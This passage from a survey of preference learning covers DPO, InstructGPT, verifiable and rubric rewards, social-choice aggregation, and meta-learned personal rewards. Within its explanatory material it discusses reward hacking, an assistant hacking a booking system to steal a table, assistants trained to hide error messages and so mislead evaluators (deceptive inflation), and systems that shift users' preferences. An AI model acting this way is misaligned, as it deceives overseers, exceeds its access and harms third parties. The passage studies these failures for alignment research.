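The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can calculate. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and inserts the result into the ordinary reward-model loss:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(*s*(rejected) − *s*(chosen))),

where *s*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]. Fitting the comparisons now changes the policy directly.

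At the start π equals π₀, so every *s* is zero and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. Predicting a preference of 73% takes a reward gap of 1. If β is 0.1, the policy must raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, to create that gap. Over a 100-word answer, this is a relative change of about 10% per word. As with a reward model, comparisons that the policy gets wrong have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

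DPO needs no critic, no reinforcement learning and no new answers during training. But it optimises the same KL-penalised objective, using the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose. The policy also contains an implicit reward model, because the quantity *s*(*y*) scores any answer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be represented in this way by some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. This implicit reward is still a proxy fitted to a limited number of human choices, and developers can no longer test the reward model before training a policy on it.

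The original tests favoured DPO, though on models of at most 6 billion parameters. One task was to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier itself. This suggests a weakness in how PPO searches, since PPO then had the better reward. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The evidence from dialogue is weaker because the researchers could not get good results from a publicly available PPO model and used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute. DPO performed about as well as this substitute. The researchers noticed that DPO's performance declined slightly late in training and left open whether this was overoptimisation.

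### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published a year before DPO, made RLHF standard for chatbots. The researchers applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue any text but often ignored what users asked for, and called the result InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used with about 13,000 prompts to train an imitation model. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so this was much quicker than showing pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the rankings and shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. They then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty on every word.

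Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from the example answers, but the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal more, since labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only to imitate those answers 73% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

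Even with the KL penalty, PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translating French. The researchers greatly reduced this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training in predicting ordinary text. They also knew that the reward differed from what they wanted, because they had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

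The labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. People who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers did, so the model had not merely learned the labellers' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues still described the result as alignment to a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

### Learned rewards in current training

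In 2025, this kind of training began to rely mainly on checks by a program instead of human judgements. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, released that January, with rules that checked whether answers were correct and in the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts from the company's report that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it found that they might be open to reward hacking in large-scale training. DeepSeek also gave up on scoring individual reasoning steps, partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct.

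*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on checks as the existing RLHF objective with the reward model replaced, so the optimisation hardly changes. A correct answer earns a positive reward and a wrong one zero. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

Some developers also drop the KL penalty. The Chinese company Zhipu AI removed it from the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026) to speed up improvement. Without the penalty, the formula for π\* no longer applies and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, although clipping still limits each step.

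A developer doesn't need learned rewards if every task has a check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not training a reward model, whose noise could dominate the learning signal. Developers still use learned rewards for open-ended conversation. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model first on tasks with checks, then on long software tasks, and only then used RLHF to improve how it follows instructions and interacts with people. By October 2026, NVIDIA was training on both kinds of reward at once. The system in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sends each answer to the appropriate check or reward model. For competitive programming, it compiles the answer, runs it against tests and gives a reward of 1 only for full credit.

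GLM-5's developers combined three sources of reward for general conversation. Rules are precise but cover only what can be stated as a rule. Score-head reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit their superficial patterns. Generative reward models, which write an assessment, are harder to exploit in this way but give less consistent scores. The developers also added answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written answers tended to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

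NVIDIA has also moved towards judges that write out their assessments. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it trained a 235-billion-parameter judge on human preference data, citing research in which such judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry models and reduced the risk of reward hacking. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this for every pair of answers to a prompt, so a group of 16 would take 120 comparisons. The developers then adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for good answers that are concise.

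A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or not, which puts it between a human preference and a program's check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards semi-verifiable. Suppose a medical answer can earn 5 points for naming the likely cause and 3 for advising a doctor's visit, and loses 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the cause and recommends an unsafe dose, but doesn't advise a visit, gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. People can see what the policy is rewarded for, but the reward still depends on the judge marking each criterion correctly. Some rewards that look like program checks also rely on a model. NVIDIA had a language model decide whether mathematics and science answers were correct when it trained a reasoning specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

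*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in merging the policy with its judge. DeepSeek stopped using score-head reward models and trained the policy itself to assess answers against rubrics, which it reports gives robust scores with few human annotations. However, a misconception that leads the model to write a bad answer can also lead it to approve that answer. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialists in different fields, then trained a single final model to match the word probabilities of more than ten of them on text the final model had written. The final model can therefore pick up the effects of a flawed reward from the specialists without being trained on that reward.

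## Does feedback show what people value, and whose values?

Even a reward model that predicts people's judgements perfectly can be a poor guide to what they value. People make mistakes when judging and see only part of what a system did. They also disagree with one another, so a single score has to represent conflicting judgements. Collecting more judgements of the same kind solves none of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

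### Telling goals from mistakes

The temptation problem Milli described also affects how people judge answers. In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, points out that someone with an addiction may approve of replies that feed it. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the person is content or wants to stop but keeps failing.

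Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

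Suppose Ana always takes the stairs instead of the lift. She may like stairs and choose what she likes, hate stairs and consistently choose what she hates, or not care and climb them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't show which is true. The formula for noisy choices has the same problem. If we replace the reward *r* with −*r* and β with −β, the product β · *r* stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. A reward model ranks options in the right order only because developers assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they value more.

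This ambiguity is much worse than the missing constant in comparison data, which doesn't change the best policy. Whatever a machine does for Ana, some reward function fits her behaviour and gives the machine at least half the largest possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so this measure can't be used to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. It also favours an absurd account in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. That program needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more, and it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic account needs much more detail. In one experiment,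 the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a realistic account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones.

Inferring what people value from their behaviour requires an assumption that observation cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People must share some of them, since they judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. The noisy-choice model is a strong assumption of this kind. It treats errors as random, so they average out over many judgements, but it cannot distinguish an error that most people make in the same direction from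 a preference.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts what a learner infers. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier, as long as the learner had the right model of the irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both concludes that the larger reward can't be much better.

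Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found one discouraging and one encouraging result about learning from demonstrations. The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. They proved that for any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed model by as little as you like in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person is peculiar, however, because their behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

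The good answer requires behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under a precise version of this condition, the error in the inferred reward satisfies

average squared error ≤ (2/*c*) · KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour),

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence between the model and the person then halves the largest possible average error. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

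In their experiments, small errors in the model never led to large errors in the reward. They simulated people who underestimate chance, who are short-sighted or who are still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers assumed that enough data would identify the reward uniquely. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this assumption can fail.

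*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more realistic assumption called *resource rationality*, which treats many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, someone who always buys the same brand may be saving effort rather than expressing a strong preference. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, and it has a reason to reject the theory that people are trying to fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people want roughly what evolution favours.

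A more cautious approach is to keep the machine uncertain about the reward. Dragan thinks this helps when the data leave a question open. If people liked answers with a few emojis, an uncertain system would not conclude that they want emojis everywhere. But uncertainty doesn't help when the feedback is consistently biased, because the system then becomes confident of the wrong thing.

### Judging what one can see

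A careful person with clear goals can still give bad feedback if they don't know what happened. Dragan imagines that you ask an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with yours. You see that you have a table and give a thumbs-up.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume an evaluator who has fixed goals and chooses according to the usual noisy formula, but sees only a record of the system's work, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what could have produced the record and judges the record by the average value of those possibilities. Ordinary RLHF treats this judgement as the value of what happened. With enough data, it therefore favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator, even if another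 policy performs better.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install some software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −10 and a skipped installation 0. A trusting user who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and values the silent log at −1, which is better than −5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its errors. A user who puts the chance at 60% values the silent log at −6, so training no longer rewards hiding them.

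Feedback from a suspicious user can also train an assistant to do things the user doesn't want. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training favours the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

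In the first failure, which they call *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the truly best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it more. In the second, *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less than the best one. They proved that if the same events always produce the same record, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, because that method learns from the same judgements.

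If developers knew exactly what evaluators believe on seeing each record, they could account for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the goal. Some information is missing however well developers model the evaluator. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so evaluators' feedback shows only the average value of the two cases, and a reward function that greatly overvalues switching them off still fits the data.

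In practice, developers don't know what evaluators believe, and people rarely form beliefs about every detail of a computer system. When the feedback determines the goal, small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. It is often more practical to show evaluators more information, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few labour-intensive judgements based on full information with many easier ones, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Experiments with language models have since shown that training can make errors harder for evaluators to notice, so what people need to see may change as the policy improves.

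### Pooled comparisons as a vote

People would still disagree even if they all judged perfectly and saw everything. For example, some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers was probably about what makes a good answer, rather than a result of carelessness. A reward model usually doesn't take the labeller's identity as an input, so it gives each answer a single score even when people value that answer differently.

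Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair of options comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the options by *Borda count*, a centuries-old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the others.

Suppose that 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

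| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Training adjusts each answer's score in the reward model until its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins in total, so the answer with more actual wins gets the higher score. Here B scores about 0.53 above A, so the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

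Without C, A would win, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included. Averaging also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone in the 55% group pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

B may still be the right choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of people rank A last. If the majority only slightly prefer A and the minority strongly dislike it, B does more good overall. But comparisons do not show how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count does rank them correctly if people's differences of opinion behave like random noise of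 equal size for every option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of what can go wrong is a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may prevent a poorer student from going to college. A method that averaged the benefits would keep the information, but it would also give great influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which they warn could be dangerous.

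They propose that the reward model should at least detect disagreement. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion was behind each choice. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

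| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement in the last row came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Using the middle of the range was no safer than using a single score. The researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them. A range of scores also doesn't determine whose view should win. When people don't need to share an answer, another option is to learn a separate reward for each person.

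### Choosing a voting rule

*Social choice theory* studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers already use a voting rule and should choose it deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about every method that trains on preferences, including those without a reward model.

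There is no neutral rule for combining people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank three options A, B, C, 4 rank them A, C, B, 9 choose B, C, A, 4 choose C, A, B, and 2 choose C, B, A. Under the Borda count, C wins. Under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which starts from the majority's choice in each pair and drops the narrowest result if the results form a cycle, B wins. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. If a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two, it must copy one person's ranking.

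In practice, designers usually give up the last requirement, as the Borda count does, and choose a rule whose faults matter least for the task. Conitzer and colleagues stress *independence of clones* for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers. This condition means that adding a near-copy of one option should not change whether a different option wins. The Borda count violates it badly. Conitzer and colleagues also show how a rule can discourage lying. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By giving a 0 instead, the third person can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

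Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the answers to each prompt, combining the rankings by a stated rule, and training the reward model on the result. Another of their proposals is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative population. The simulated vote can include people who gave little feedback, but its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts their ratings. They would also let people comment in their own words and train a model to turn the comments into ratings, a task they describe as a form of meta-learning.

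Classical voting theory doesn't fit chatbots perfectly, because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers. Those answers also change as developers train the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the task as both steering AI towards human values and finding fair principles for including the different values people hold.

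### Training for votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind had an AI design rules for dividing a common fund, with the explicit objective of winning people's votes. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into the fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group. The fund grew by 60%, and the rules divided it among the players.

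The researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rules that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested the rules on new people, and used the results to improve the simulation. In the final tests, each group played under the AI's rules and a rival set, then voted on which to use for a last, paid round. Each set's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

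| Rival rules | Votes for the AI's rules |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back what they put in, plus growth | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of one's coins put in | 54.5% |
| AI rules trained on simulated players who only maximise their earnings | 57.2% |
| Rules applied by people trained for the task | 63.3% |

The winning rules mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less, but they gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Using data from real people made a practical difference, because rules trained on selfish simulated players took so much from the richest player that this player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. In the most unequal groups, however, the AI won 47.4% of the votes against the rules based on fractions, which was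 not reliably different from an even split.

This design avoids several problems with ordinary feedback. People voted after living with the consequences, and the researchers stated the voting rule openly. But a game lasting half an hour has few hidden consequences, and the AI still learned from simulated voters as a proxy for real ones. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective like those in constitutions. They present the method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, not as a form of government by AI.

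### Preferences or norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from preferences, as all these voting rules do. A preference shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. People work out their preferences from their values, and sometimes those values don't produce a clear ranking. Someone choosing between a democracy where they would probably be poor and a rich country without political freedom may think neither option is better, without thinking they are equal. A single score can't represent this. Preferences also change, and can adapt to bad circumstances. A system that serves whatever people want at the moment has an incentive to change what they want, like an assistant that persuades you to prefer a restaurant with tables available.

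Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what you want, leaves hard choices to you, respects your values even when a passing wish conflicts with them, and refuses to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually say which answer is more helpful or truthful according to instructions, rather than which they would like for themselves. Their choices, like those of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, are evidence about a standard.

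The best theoretical defence of preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His 1955 theorem implies that an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities (numbers that represent how strongly they prefer each outcome) if three conditions hold. Every person's choices, and the AI's, must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, everybody must have the same beliefs about the facts, and the AI must prefer one option to another whenever everybody does. The third condition is hard to reject. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should count everyone equally. But the theorem supports adding up utilities, which comparisons can't measure, so it doesn't justify the Borda count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the axioms, because a rational person can leave some options unranked.

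A more practical defence is that relying on preferences leaves the decision with the person affected. Developers who override what people say they want, in the name of those people's deeper values, may simply be substituting their own judgement. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about correcting feedback for human biases. They warn that there may be no "true" values behind the biases, and that the power to correct could become a way to remove inconvenient opinions. Defenders can also broaden the idea of preferences to include what people would want if they were better informed, and what they want for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such refinements as partial solutions, and accept ordinary reward models for limited tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade comfort against time.

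The case for norms is therefore strongest for general assistants that people use for months or years, where satisfying each request could leave them worse off. Norms give developers a reason not to feed an addiction even when the user approves. But somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets the norm, and asking raters about norms instead of preferences won't help them see hidden errors. People also disagree about norms, including how far an assistant should protect users from their own choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to settle such disputes by agreement instead of by adding up preferences, which protects minorities better but requires a way to decide when agreement fails.

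## Can a system learn how to learn people's preferences?

Many disagreements don't need to be settled, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that can't distinguish between users can always give the more popular answer, which disappoints the same 49% every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that can distinguish between them can avoid both problems.

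An ordinary user might compare half a dozen pairs of options before losing patience, which is too few to fit a reward model from scratch. Meta-learning in the strict sense uses other people's choices to learn how preferences tend to vary, so a new user's few choices only have to show where their preferences fall within that variation.

### Learning a good starting point

The best-known method is *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which means making small changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Applied to preferences, one round of training runs as follows:

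1. Take a few users and divide each user's comparisons into a *support set* for learning and a *query set* for checking.
2. Start every user from the same parameters θ and make an *inner update* on the support set: θᵢ = θ − α · ∇L(θ; support set of user *i*). Here L is the Bradley–Terry loss, ∇L is its slope and α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted model θᵢ on the same user's query set.
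4. Make an *outer update* to the shared starting point: θ ← θ − β · ∇ Σ L(θᵢ; query set of user *i*), where β is a second step size and the sum runs over the users.

When a new person arrives, the system makes only the inner update.

Ordinary training optimises the parameters to fit everybody's choices without further adjustment, whereas MAML optimises them to fit well after one small adjustment to each person, even if they fit nobody well beforehand. The outer update must therefore account for how moving the starting point changes the inner update. For a model with one parameter, this means multiplying the slope of the query loss at θᵢ by 1 − α · L″(θ), where L″ is the curvature of the support loss.

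### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues use MAML in a system called Meta Reward Modeling. They don't adapt a whole network to each user. Instead, they write a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few *base functions* that all users share:

*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵢ₁ · φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵢₖ · φₖ(*x*, *y*).

The inner update changes only the user's weights *w*ᵢ, starting from a shared initial value *w*₀. The outer update improves both *w*₀ and the base functions.

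Suppose there are two base functions, one scoring how detailed an answer is and the other how plain its language is. (In a real system the functions have no such labels, and training determines what they measure.) The starting weights are 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for plainness. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for plainness, and answer B scores 1 and 2. A's reward is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and B's is 1.4, so the system predicts a 69% probability that a new user will prefer A.

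The user picks B. The inner update moves each weight by the step size, times the 0.69 of probability that the system had put on the wrong answer, times the difference between B and A on that base function. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become

detail: 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.69 × (1 − 3) = 0.32,
plainness: 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.69 × (2 − 1) = 0.54.

The predicted preference for B rises from 31% to 47%. The update also changes predictions for other questions. If answer C scores 2 and 1, and answer D scores 1 and 2, the predicted preference for D rises from 45% to 55%. If this pair is in the user's query set and the user chose D, the loss on it falls from 0.80 to 0.59. The outer update then adjusts the starting weights and base functions so that the same kind of update would lower this loss further.

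Some users are harder to fit than others, and a system that minimises the average loss can neglect them. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's query loss by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L*ᵢ* − τ)/γ)),

where τ is a threshold that about half the users in a batch exceed and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. With their setting of γ = 0.5, a loss that is 0.5 above the threshold counts at 73% of its value, and one that is 0.5 below it counts at 27%.

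They tested the system on real people's choices from two datasets. The first, PRISM, supplied data from 1,287 people who judged chatbots' replies in about six conversations each. The second supplied comparisons of Reddit post summaries by 40 annotators. Half of the people in each dataset were left out of training, and some of their choices were used for the inner update. The table gives the percentage of these new people's remaining choices that each method predicted correctly. For the Reddit data, training used 100 comparisons from each annotator.

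| Method | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| The user's earlier choices as input (GPO) | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| A summary of the user in numbers as input (VPL) | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| A written description of the user as input (SynthesizeMe) | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Each user as a mixture of typical users (PAL) | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Weights on shared functions, without meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.1 | 68.6 |
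| Meta Reward Modeling, older base model | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

Cai and colleagues report an improvement of around 1.5% relative to the best rival, but they got this figure with a newer base model than most of the rivals used. With the older base model, their system is 0.4 percentage points ahead of the best rival on each dataset.

On PRISM, no method gained much from personalisation, and PAL and LoRe did worse than a single model for everybody. Meta Reward Modeling also did worse than the single model when Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and trained each user's weights independently (63.1%). Much of the benefit of a learned starting point may therefore be that it stops personalisation from making predictions worse. The inner update on PRISM was also a single step with a step size of only 0.001, which may leave a new person's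 reward close to the shared one.

### Learning new tasks from a few answers

Few-shot learning has produced larger gains in robotics, where the system has to learn a new task instead of a new person's taste. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used MAML to train a reward model on ten simulated robot tasks, then tested it on six others, such as opening a drawer. The robot succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them, with a twentieth of the comparisons used by PEBBLE, an earlier method. Whenever new answers arrived, the system went back to the MAML-trained model and refitted it to all the answers, which worked better than continuing from the latest version.

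In these tests a program answered the questions by looking up the task's built-in reward. People found the questions harder, because the system chose pairs of clips for which its reward models' predictions differed most, and the two clips often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such questions and added more pairs chosen at random. With these changes, people could teach the simulated robot to close a window, a task PEBBLE failed to learn from human answers.

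*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) focuses on which questions to ask. Its system, ANOLE, trains on many goals in advance, then identifies a new one by playing a version of Twenty Questions in which some answers may be wrong. Suppose it will ask ten questions and allows for up to two wrong answers. After four questions, a candidate goal that agrees with every answer so far remains possible if at most two of the other six answers contradict it, which can happen in 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 ways. A candidate that has conflicted with one answer remains possible in 7 ways, and one that has conflicted with two in just 1 way. ANOLE adds up these counts over all the candidates and asks the question that comes closest to halving the total whichever answer it gets.

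With ten questions and a simulated user who answered wrongly 20% of the time, this method worked better than a search that discards a candidate after one conflict. Ren and colleagues also tested it with 200 human answers for each of three tasks. On average, 6.2% of these answers were wrong, and the robots did better than with the simulated user. But the participants saw the intended direction of movement on screen, so their answers conveyed a goal that the researchers had assigned.

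### Learning new people from a few answers

Barreto and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum as Meta Reward Modeling, but without inner and outer updates. Their system learns the base functions, which they call *reward features*, together with a set of weights for each rater. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

They also proved a bound on the difference between such a system's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, this bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes, because the raters may not be typical. It falls to zero as the number of raters grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a separately drawn rater, although this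 may be impractical.

In their main experiment, the system saw ten choices from each of 500 new users and then predicted 70.5% of their other choices, compared with 62.6% for a single shared model. Fitting new weights to the shared model's features achieved only 62.9%, so distinguishing between raters from the start mattered. But all 500 users were simulated. Each of them liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and chose the answer with the higher total. Their tastes were therefore exactly the weighted sums that the model assumes. LoRe has almost the same design, and with real people it did worse than the shared model on PRISM and only 0.8 points better on Reddit.

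Barreto and colleagues also tested the system on two datasets, using existing reward models trained on human preferences in place of users. They used eight reward models for one dataset and ten for the other, and each in turn served as the new user while the rest served as raters. The system matched or beat the shared model in most cases. The researchers had first removed the examples on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, so the tests contained more disagreement than the original data.

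*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a user's earlier choices into the prompt and trains the language model to favour the answer that the same user picked for a different question. After training on many users, the model adapts to a new one by reading their choices, without an update for each person. In a second version, the model first writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and bases its answer on both the description and the choices.

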